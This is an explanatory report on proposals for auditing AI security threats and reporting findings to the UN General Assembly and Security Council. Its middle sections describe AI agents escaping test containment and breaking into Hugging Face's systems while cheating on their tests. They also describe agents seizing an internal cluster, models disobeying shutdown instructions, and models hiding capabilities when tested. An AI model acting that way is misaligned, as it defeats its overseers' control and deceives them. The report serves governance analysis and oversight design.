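# Auditing AI Security Threats and Reporting Them to the UN General Assembly and Security Council

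## What would it mean to audit AI security threats for the United Nations?

In an audit of AI security threats for the United Nations, an independent international body would examine advanced AI for dangers to international peace and security, reach a formal conclusion, and submit it to the UN's two main political organs, the General Assembly and the Security Council. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors already do something like this, but as of December 2026 no body does it for AI.

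The UN has a standing group of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. *AI explained*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". By contrast, the Security Council has debated AI repeatedly but has no systematic way to draw on technical expertise, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. A dedicated new Council body would need agreement among the permanent members, and the Center sees none. On November 24, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking the Council for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, under credible and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

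### The two organs

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss any question of international peace and security, start studies, set up subsidiary bodies and approve the UN's budget, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. On matters of peace and security it can only recommend, so a government can ignore an Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly's practical power lies more in the bodies it can create and fund, such as the Scientific Panel.

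The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the Charter, the UN's founding treaty, every UN member state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council also decides whether a threat to the peace exists, and it can impose sanctions or authorize force, according to the United Nations' *Peace and Security*. However, any one of the five permanent members can veto a decision unless it is procedural. Critics blame the growing use of the veto for the Council's paralysis over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Security Council*.

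### What counts as an AI security threat

Here, "AI security threat" means misuse, loss of human control, theft of powerful models, or military use. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, although military systems are often narrower and less advanced.

*Misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the Security Council the example of someone using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

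The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines *loss of control* as cases where people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts by itself. This can happen without a malicious user. The best-known example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models by running them as agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to agents trying to cheat on their test.

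*Theft* concerns a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model can do. An intelligence service that copied a frontier model's weights from a laboratory's servers could run the model on its own machines without having paid to train it, and could try to remove the developer's restrictions.

*Military use* covers AI in weapons, targeting and command. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council in September 2025 that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the statement. An independent examiner might check a claim like this, which comes from one party to the conflict.

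The categories overlap, since a thief may steal a model to use in cyberattacks or to supply to an army. They also need different examiners. Someone with access to a company's laboratory can test what a model would do for a malicious user and how well the company contains the model and guards its weights, but would learn almost nothing there about how an air force picks its targets.

Some officials and scientists use a broader list of threats. In his November speech, Guterres included AI-driven falsehoods and the commercial and geopolitical race among the risks to peace. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, lists concentration of power alongside misuse and loss of control. Any mandate would have to specify whether it covers these risks. Concentration of power, at least, is hard to examine by testing a system or inspecting a site, which is a practical reason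 for the narrower list.

### Four ways to learn about a danger

People use the word "audit" loosely for several activities that differ in who supplies the evidence, who judges it and against what standard.

| | Who supplies the evidence? | Who judges it? | Against what standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The party involved, usually the developer or the victim | The same party | Often none beyond its own rules |
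| Scientific assessment | Researchers, mostly through published work | A panel of experts | The state of scientific knowledge |
| Audit | The party under examination, which opens records, systems and staff to the auditors | An independent auditor | A standard stated in advance |
| Treaty verification | The state, through declarations and access for inspectors | Inspectors, then a body of member states | The state's obligations under the treaty |

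The Hugging Face break-in shows how much these differences matter, because within ten weeks it led to an incident report, a scientific assessment and something close to an audit.

OpenAI's account of August 26 is the incident report. OpenAI had more of the evidence than anyone else, and it disclosed much that reflected poorly on the company. But an incident report depends on the party involved noticing and understanding the event. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorized message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the board was for. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, four days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion.

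METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out the near-audit. Three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and that they took no payment. Their analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

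This was independent work with real access, but it falls short of an audit for two reasons. First, its scope was limited. OpenAI chose the period, July 7 to 13, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers therefore had no brief to examine the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's internal research clusters, which OpenAI dates to July 19. Second, the researchers had no standard to apply. They asked what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI had met some duty. Greenblatt calls the access an excellent precedent for independent investigation, which seems fair, though it is a precedent for investigation at a company's invitation. METR has since asked for a more regular process, in which companies log such incidents systematically and outsiders investigate the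 worst of them or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The Scientific Panel then published an assessment on September 21. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had proposed a similar body, a commission modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that would convene experts and build scientific consensus. The UN's version documents where scientists agree and disagree but does not prescribe policy, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), so its conclusions about the break-in are general. The Panel holds that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can keep more capable agents under control, but it declines to predict a severe loss of control. It does not rule on whether OpenAI broke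 an obligation.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize that restraint in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the Panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, meaning the fit between its goals and its developers' intentions, whereas they see a failure of corporate oversight. This is a little hard on the Panel, which did name neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson. Still, the disagreement is difficult to settle, in large part because there was no standard to apply. If states had agreed beforehand on how a developer must contain a model during dangerous tests, an auditor could have compared OpenAI's arrangements with the rule.

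Treaty verification supplies a standard, which the other methods lack. A state makes a promise, declares what it has, and lets inspectors check. Because the state agreed to the standard, it cannot easily call it unfair. States have no such common baseline for frontier AI, and Guterres asked for one in his November speech. An AI audit could start without a treaty, using a standard that companies accept or that the Assembly recommends, but a company or government that disliked the result could then reject it more easily.

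### Evidence, finding, referral

Auditing AI security threats for the United Nations would involve three steps. Auditors gather evidence and reach a finding, which is their formal conclusion about a threat or the breach of a standard. A referral then formally puts the finding before the General Assembly or the Security Council. Nuclear inspection has the same three steps. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot itself punish anyone, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how its inspectors report to the agency's board, which can take a case of non-compliance to the Security Council.

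Suppose that auditors suspect a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

- *Without evidence*, they have only the company's summary of its own safety tests. Their finding repeats what the company chose to disclose, and a government that distrusts the company can dismiss it.
- *Without a finding*, the auditors run the tests themselves and send the raw results to New York. Fifteen delegations hand the same results to fifteen sets of advisers. The company's home government reads them as reassuring and a rival government as alarming, and no one has the standing to say which reading is better.
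- *Without a referral*, the auditors conclude that the danger is real and tell the company and its national regulator. Other countries, which an epidemic would also reach, may never learn of it, and neither UN organ has anything before it to discuss.

Only part of this process took place after the July break-in. Outside researchers had some of the evidence, but nobody made a finding against a standard or a referral. The subject reached the Security Council anyway, because France held the Council's rotating presidency in September and convened a meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the speakers as the scientist Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Bengio's panel has no powers of inspection. They were useful witnesses,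 but a different president might have chosen others or held no meeting.

The finding is probably the hardest step to define, because it can be about a breach or a threat, and either can exist without the other. A company might follow every rule and still hold a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or it might break a record-keeping rule and endanger nobody. Auditors can establish a breach by comparing conduct with the written rules, but to find a threat they must judge what might happen. This is closer to scientific assessment, though with better evidence.

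Under the UN Charter, the Security Council must itself determine that a "threat to the peace" exists before it can use its strongest powers. The Center on International Cooperation says the question of when AI would qualify is underdeveloped. It also points out that the Council's founders had in mind identifiable actors and conduct that could be attributed to them, while dangers from AI often involve private companies and systems that outsiders can hardly observe. Auditors could not make the determination for the Council, but they could establish which system did what and who was running it, which the Council has no means of doing itself.

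### Why both organs

A body that reported only to the Council would leave out most states. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that on September 23, the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia has no permanent seat on the Council, but in the Assembly it has the same vote as the United States, where OpenAI is based. Guterres said in November that most states have had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their futures.

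The reason to report findings to the Security Council is that only the Council could order a government to take steps it would refuse to take voluntarily, such as admitting inspectors or cutting off an armed group's access to a model. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes, so either could stop the Council from acting on a finding about its own companies or armed forces. If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly may take up the matter and recommend collective measures.

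The Security Council and the General Assembly have not always discussed the same dangers. At their back-to-back AI meetings in September 2025, the Council discussed military uses of AI and the Assembly's meeting did not, Klare reports. The Assembly can discuss military uses, and it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*. Even so, a finding about autonomous weapons sent only to the Assembly's general dialogue on AI might have reached an audience that had come to discuss economic growth and medicine.

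Reporting to both the General Assembly and the Security Council has drawbacks. The Assembly may not make recommendations on a situation while the Council is dealing with it, so a Council that took up a finding and then did nothing could prevent the Assembly from making recommendations too. A report that 193 governments receive will also not stay secret for long, which is a serious problem if it describes a weakness that someone could use to steal a model.

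## Who has proposed such a function, and what did they propose?

Since 2023, UN officials, scientists, campaigners and company executives have called for some part of this function. Their proposals differ on whom the body would examine and under what authority, which organ would receive its findings, and what would trigger a report. Most are fairly clear about whom to examine, but hardly any are clear about where the findings should go.

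### 2023: three models and a working group

In July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, Guterres welcomed calls from some countries for a new UN body to support global efforts to govern AI. According to ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), he named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

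A body modelled on the nuclear agency would send inspectors, one modelled on ICAO would check whether governments supervise their industries properly, and one modelled on the climate panel would not inspect anyone. Guterres supported the idea of such a body without specifying a design. In December 2024 he reminded the Council that he had welcomed an entity to "establish and administer internationally agreed frameworks and mechanisms of monitoring and governance", according to a United Nations transcript. The entity's role would include monitoring and depend on agreement among states, but his statement doesn't specify whom it would monitor or who would read the results.

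Zeng Yi, who directs an AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggested something smaller at the July 2023 meeting. He asked the Council to consider a working group on the near-term and long-term challenges that AI poses to international peace and security. The group would have worked for the Council and reported its findings directly to it. But the Council's working groups consist of diplomats from its member states, and Zeng did not suggest having anyone gather technical evidence for them.

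A more detailed plan came from Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, among them Bengio. The scientific commission in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* was one of four institutions they sketched. Another, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, comes closer to an auditor. It would set international safety standards, help governments to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho's group described several degrees of monitoring, from the least to the most intrusive:

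- States report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change.
- The organization examines each country's rules, and in some cases whether the government enforces them. ICAO works this way, as does the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering.
- Inspectors detect and visit large data centers, which is partly analogous to nuclear safeguards.

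The choice determines whether auditors examine regulators or AI companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, an ICAO-style auditor would have asked whether American regulators had a rule about containing models during dangerous tests, but would not have examined OpenAI's logs. An inspector at the data center might have, but Ho's group expected that the more intrusive the monitoring was, the harder states would find it to agree on. Each government would worry that its rivals were secretly cheating, or that inspectors would take its secrets. Automated monitoring of large training runs, perhaps by AI, might ease the second worry.

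The organization's authority would come from states that chose to adopt its standards. To persuade states to take part, Ho's group suggested that only participants get access to AI technology or computing power. States could also refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification.

The description of the organization doesn't mention the General Assembly or the Security Council, possibly in part because of these incentives. If enough large markets banned imports of uncertified AI, an adverse finding would have consequences without a UN vote, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. But an import ban would do little about military systems or models that a government kept for its own use. It would also harm any country that depended on the banned AI.

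### The Advisory Body's retreat from verification

Guterres had meanwhile appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), listed seven functions that international institutions should perform. One was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. Another was to hold governments and companies accountable under agreed norms.

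The dangers on its list overlap heavily with the AI security threats defined above, and a systemic vulnerability or a disruption to international stability would trigger a report.

The Advisory Body based its ideas for reporting on the nuclear agency's safety and security practices, which concern accidents and theft, rather than on the safeguards that detect diversion to weapons. It also cited the World Health Organization's disease surveillance and the way central banks watch for risks to the whole financial system. It suggested something like the Universal Periodic Review, a UN process that examines each state's human rights record, for accountability. These arrangements rely heavily on information that governments supply, so they resemble incident reporting more than an audit.

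In a table at the end of its report, the Advisory Body did propose verification schemes to ensure that the design, deployment and use of AI systems complied with international law. It thought the UN might need 36 months to set these up, compared with 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment. Counted from the report's publication in December 2023, the 36 months end in December 2026. The UN has set up its scientific assessment but has not set up a verification scheme.

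The Advisory Body's interim report did not choose an institution to carry out these functions. In describing monitoring and compliance, the Advisory Body did not name the General Assembly or the Security Council as a recipient of reports. It argued that the UN has "unique legitimacy" to develop norms on challenges to international security, but warned that the UN should not try to be the only arbiter of AI.

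The final version of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommended three more modest measures in place of an agency: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect the various initiatives.

This choice fits the problems the Advisory Body had come to focus on, which were representation, coordination and implementation. It had compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 countries belonged to none. A dialogue open to every state might give those 118 a voice, which an inspectorate would not have done. The Advisory Body still left room for a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and verify, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

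Although the Advisory Body complained that compliance with AI rules often rests on voluntary action, it proposed that states share news of incidents voluntarily. They would do this at the policy dialogue, which could meet on the margins of the General Assembly, and only for significant incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". The Hugging Face break-in might not have met this high threshold, since the agents attacked a company and did not overwhelm any government.

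The scientific panel would also issue special reports when new risks emerged, and the dialogue could discuss them. The UN has since set up both the panel and the dialogue, though neither audits anyone. This is the only proposal here that the UN has largely put into practice.

### Treaties that start with a threshold

Several groups outside the UN drafted treaties that would grant much stronger powers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these plans and added its own.

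Most of the plans regulate an AI model once its developer has used more than a certain amount of computation, or compute, to train it. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which may be more dangerous. Compute is also practical to inspect, because it can be counted and depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain.

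The proposed compute thresholds differ by as much as a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk.

Some plans add further thresholds. Bilge's plan would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban everyone, including that laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

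Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who studied compute thresholds, thought regulators might have to revise them every couple of months, which would be very fast for a treaty conference.

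The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on judgements of risk instead. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. If a model exceeded a "tolerable" level of risk, only an international joint laboratory could develop it. If it exceeded an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop it until adequate safety and control measures existed. Test results would help determine whether a developer could continue.

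This test is closer to the actual concern than a count of operations, but it relies far more on the auditors' judgment. Two competent teams should get roughly the same figure for a model's training compute, but they might well disagree about whether its risks are tolerable. If their answer could cause a company to lose a project, the company and its government would have strong reasons to contest it.

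Scholefield and her co-authors combined a compute threshold with audits in their own plan, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above the threshold, the treaty would require audits of three things:

- *the model*, including whether it has dangerous capabilities;
- *information security*, which bears on whether someone could steal the model;
- *governance*, meaning how the developer makes and supervises its decisions.

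Auditing all three makes sense in light of what happened at OpenAI. Tests of the models might have revealed that they could break into other companies' systems. Those tests would not have shown that OpenAI's leaders had failed to understand an earlier warning sign, but a governance audit might have.

An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The plan could build on institutes that several governments already have, including those of the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Because these are national bodies, they would need a higher authority to turn to if the network ordered a pause and the company's own government backed the company. The plan's outline does not give that role to the Security Council or the General Assembly.

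The burden of proof also matters. The UK institute, which probably has as much experience of testing frontier models as any government body, has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti has argued that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology, for instance, is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon. He would therefore design tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers by requiring them to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

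When tests are inconclusive, as must often happen, auditors have no finding to report under Righetti's approach. Under Miotti and Wasil's approach, they would report that the developer has failed to show that the model is safe. This would produce many more reports, but governments could more easily dismiss each of them as lacking proof of danger.

### Early warnings for member states

A 2025 report for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, brought these ideas back to the UN. It dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It called for an international certification system, a UN convention, a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible, and a Global AGI Observatory to give member states early warnings.

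Certification is the part that most resembles an audit, since someone would have to examine a developer's system before certifying it. The UK institute's warning about what tests can establish therefore applies to it. The observatory's work would be closer to scientific assessment, but its reports would be more urgent. An early warning should arrive before anyone is harmed, unlike reports of the incidents that the Advisory Body wanted states to share.

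The warnings would go to the governments that make up the Assembly, which brings them closer to the Assembly than most proposals would. This is still not a referral, because a government can take no action on a warning, and the Assembly as a body does not have to consider it unless a state asks for a debate.

### September 2026: the briefers ask for incident reporting

Bengio and the three chief executives spoke more about incidents than about training thresholds when they briefed the Security Council on September 23, 2026. All four asked for some kind of incident reporting or disclosure, according to Xinhua, but they had different systems in mind.

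Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting one. Anthropic had reported four cases over the summer in which its Claude models reached other organizations' real systems during tests, but without an agreed definition, each company decides for itself whether such a case is worth reporting. Bengio also called for frontier AI to be licensed, Stanciuc reports. Licensing goes well beyond notification, because the authority needs a standard, evidence that the developer meets it and the power to refuse a license.

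Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents. Governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure would share new threats and vulnerabilities through secure channels. Altman also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This is close to Miotti and Wasil's rule, but in Xinhua's account Altman did not say who outside the company would judge the evidence.

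Amodei went further toward verification than the other executives. He proposed systems that states could use to assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments, common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and notification of AI incidents "significant to global security".

He suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This would appeal to an auditor because hardly any government would openly defend the forbidden conduct. But such a ban applies to what people do with a model. Auditors at a company could find out whether its model would help make a weapon, but not whether a laboratory elsewhere was using a model for that purpose.

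Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, wanted stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He suggested, among other measures, mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the detailed records of what an agent did. He wanted to help the global community understand the risks, whereas Altman's secure channels would give information to selected recipients. Hugging Face had been the victim of the July break-in, so Delangue knew how much an outsider depends on the other side's records. The company also earns its money from openly shared models, which fits his preference for openness.

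The executives' support is useful because auditors will find it easier to work with companies that have publicly accepted common standards. But incident reporting is the least intrusive of the proposed methods, and it leaves the company in control of the evidence. A duty to notify would not have helped OpenAI connect its agents to the July break-in sooner unless it had also made the company monitor them better.

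In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked for the notices to go to the Security Council or the General Assembly. According to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Amodei did argue that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Council, rather than only for economic or technology ministries. This is an argument for the Council's attention, but it applies equally to a single briefing and to regular reports.

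### November 2026: Guterres's framework

On November 23, five weeks before leaving office, Guterres returned to the subject at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year.

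He repeated the call to the Security Council the next day and was clearer than in 2023 about whom the oversight should cover. He said the companies that build AI systems had to be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology had been (Xinhua).

In Bridgetown, Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. This is a much lower threshold than the one his Advisory Body set in 2024, and probably a better one. If a model escapes a test environment and someone stops it within minutes, no state agency has to respond and global security is unharmed, but other developers could learn a good deal from the case. The drawback is that near misses are likely to far outnumber disasters, and the Security Council could not sensibly discuss each one, so someone would have to sort them first.

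Other leaders at the summit proposed ways to enforce standards. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that governments' ability to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of buying it. In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Like the import restrictions that Ho's group had suggested, both ideas would let buyers enforce a standard without waiting for the Security Council.

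The framework has no text yet. Guterres left open whether the overseers would be a new agency, an existing body or a network, and in the accounts of his two speeches he did not say to whom they would report. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework.

### Where the findings would go

None of the proposals compared here expressly names both the General Assembly and the Security Council as recipients of an auditor's findings. Zeng's working group would have served the Council. The Advisory Body's final report proposes reporting incidents to a dialogue that might meet alongside the Assembly, and the AGI observatory would warn member states. Neither organ appears as a recipient in the description of the Advanced AI Governance Organization, the interim report's monitoring and compliance functions, the outline of the Conditional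 AI Safety Treaty, or Scholefield and colleagues' summary of the Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges.

This may be partly because these proposals put the decision elsewhere. A licensing authority can refuse a license, a network of institutes can order a pause, and a government can close its market. An auditor working with one of these bodies needs the UN mainly when a government protects a company that will not comply, or when the danger comes from the government itself. The Security Council is also most likely to be divided in those cases.

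| Proposal | Whom would it examine? | On what authority? | Who would receive the findings? | What would trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New UN entity (Guterres, 2023) | Not specified | Internationally agreed frameworks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Council working group (Zeng, 2023) | Nobody; it would consider AI's challenges to peace | The Security Council | The Security Council | Not specified |
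| Advanced AI Governance Organization (2023) | Governments, possibly data centers | Standards that states adopt, or a later agreement | No UN organ named | Not specified; presumably non-compliance |
| Advisory Body's interim report (2023) | AI systems, from design to use | Binding or non-binding norms | No UN organ named | Systemic vulnerabilities and disruptions to international stability |
| Advisory Body's final report (2024) | Nobody | Voluntary sharing | A policy dialogue, possibly alongside the General Assembly | Incidents that strain state agencies; new risks |
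| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (2024) | Developers of high-risk models | A framework convention | No UN organ named in the summary | Risk above an agreed level |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Developers above a compute threshold | A treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | Crossing the threshold, which starts the audits |
| AGI observatory and certification (2025) | AGI developers, through certification | A UN convention | Member states | Early signs of danger |
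| Bengio (September 2026) | Frontier developers, through licensing | International cooperation | Not specified | Incidents under a common definition |
| Altman (September 2026) | Frontier AI, against common standards | International cooperation | Governments, infrastructure operators and experts | Incidents, new threats and vulnerabilities |
| Amodei (September 2026) | Frontier AI and states' commitments | Narrow agreements and common standards | States, for evaluations; not specified for incidents | Incidents significant to global security |
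| Delangue (September 2026) | Companies' agents, through their traces | Mandatory disclosure | The global community | AI incidents |
| Risk management framework (Guterres, November 2026) | Companies that build advanced AI | A multilateral framework | No UN organ named | Serious incidents and near misses |

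## What do the General Assembly and the Security Council already hear about AI risks?

The General Assembly has a standing scientific panel on AI and an annual conference that discusses the panel's reports. The Security Council has no such panel or conference, and mostly hears about AI when one of its members arranges a meeting. Neither the Assembly nor the Council receives the results of AI audits.

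### The Scientific Panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the Scientific Panel's mandate. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and members must disclose any conflicts of interest throughout their terms.

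The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel, according to the Inquirer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the chosen 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

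The Panel's task is to synthesize and analyze existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must publish one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and it can add thematic briefs. Its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. On June 19, 2026, the Assembly held an informal plenary meeting for a briefing on the Panel.

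The Assembly limited the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel takes this to exclude autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. It can therefore study whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but not whether an army's laboratory is using the same model for the same purpose. Theft is hard to classify as military or non-military, because a spy who copies a company's model weights may be working for an army.

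The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that UN officials support its work but do not direct its science or approve its findings. Its funding is less secure. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide staff within existing resources, and invited voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies. Contributions must be made public, which helps, but an auditor funded this way by AI companies would find it hard to convince people that it was independent. The Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027.

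### What the Panel has found

The Panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures through May, according to a United Nations transcript. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on it. This makes the report harder to dismiss as alarmist, but it may be less informative for a government that wants early warning of an unlikely disaster, because it leaves out whatever the members could not agree on.

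On loss of control, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, some systems disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at recognizing when they are being tested, and might then hide what they can do. A model could therefore behave well during an audit and differently afterwards.

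The Panel's strongest evidence of potential for misuse concerned hacking. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best systems succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 22.6% a year earlier. These abilities can help defenders repair software, but attackers can also use them to break in.

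The Panel was much less sure about biological weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use an engineered pathogen, but the Panel said the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. It listed this among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

The Panel bases all of this on work published by others, including some of the companies whose models are in question. For example, it cites Anthropic's announcement of the effort to use advanced models defensively. The Panel acknowledges that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without rigorous outside assessment like that of medicines and aircraft, it says, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It adds that most countries, including many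 rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. The Panel does not recommend an international auditor, but these observations are a large part of the case for one.

The report's figures stopped two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in became the subject of the Panel's first thematic brief on September 21. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists the brief's sources as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a goal that conflicts with what humans intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had occurred together in this case, outside a laboratory.

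The Panel drew an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity, which companies know how to improve. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they have done so. If this is right, better barriers might work only until agents understood them well enough to plan around them.

Tucker and colleagues, who had objected to the brief's emphasis on alignment, also asked why the Panel chose this incident first and criticized the Panel's opacity. The choice of incident is easy to defend, because few others have left so much public evidence. But the Panel can examine an incident closely only after the people involved have released their records, so the best-documented cases will get the most attention, and they may not be the most dangerous.

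### No power to inspect

Under Resolution 79/325, the Panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, but it cannot demand documents, question a company's staff, test a model or enter a data center. If OpenAI had kept its records private, the Panel would have had no way to obtain them.

The Panel also declines to say whether anyone else should have such powers. At the July launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to analyze models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicize its work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

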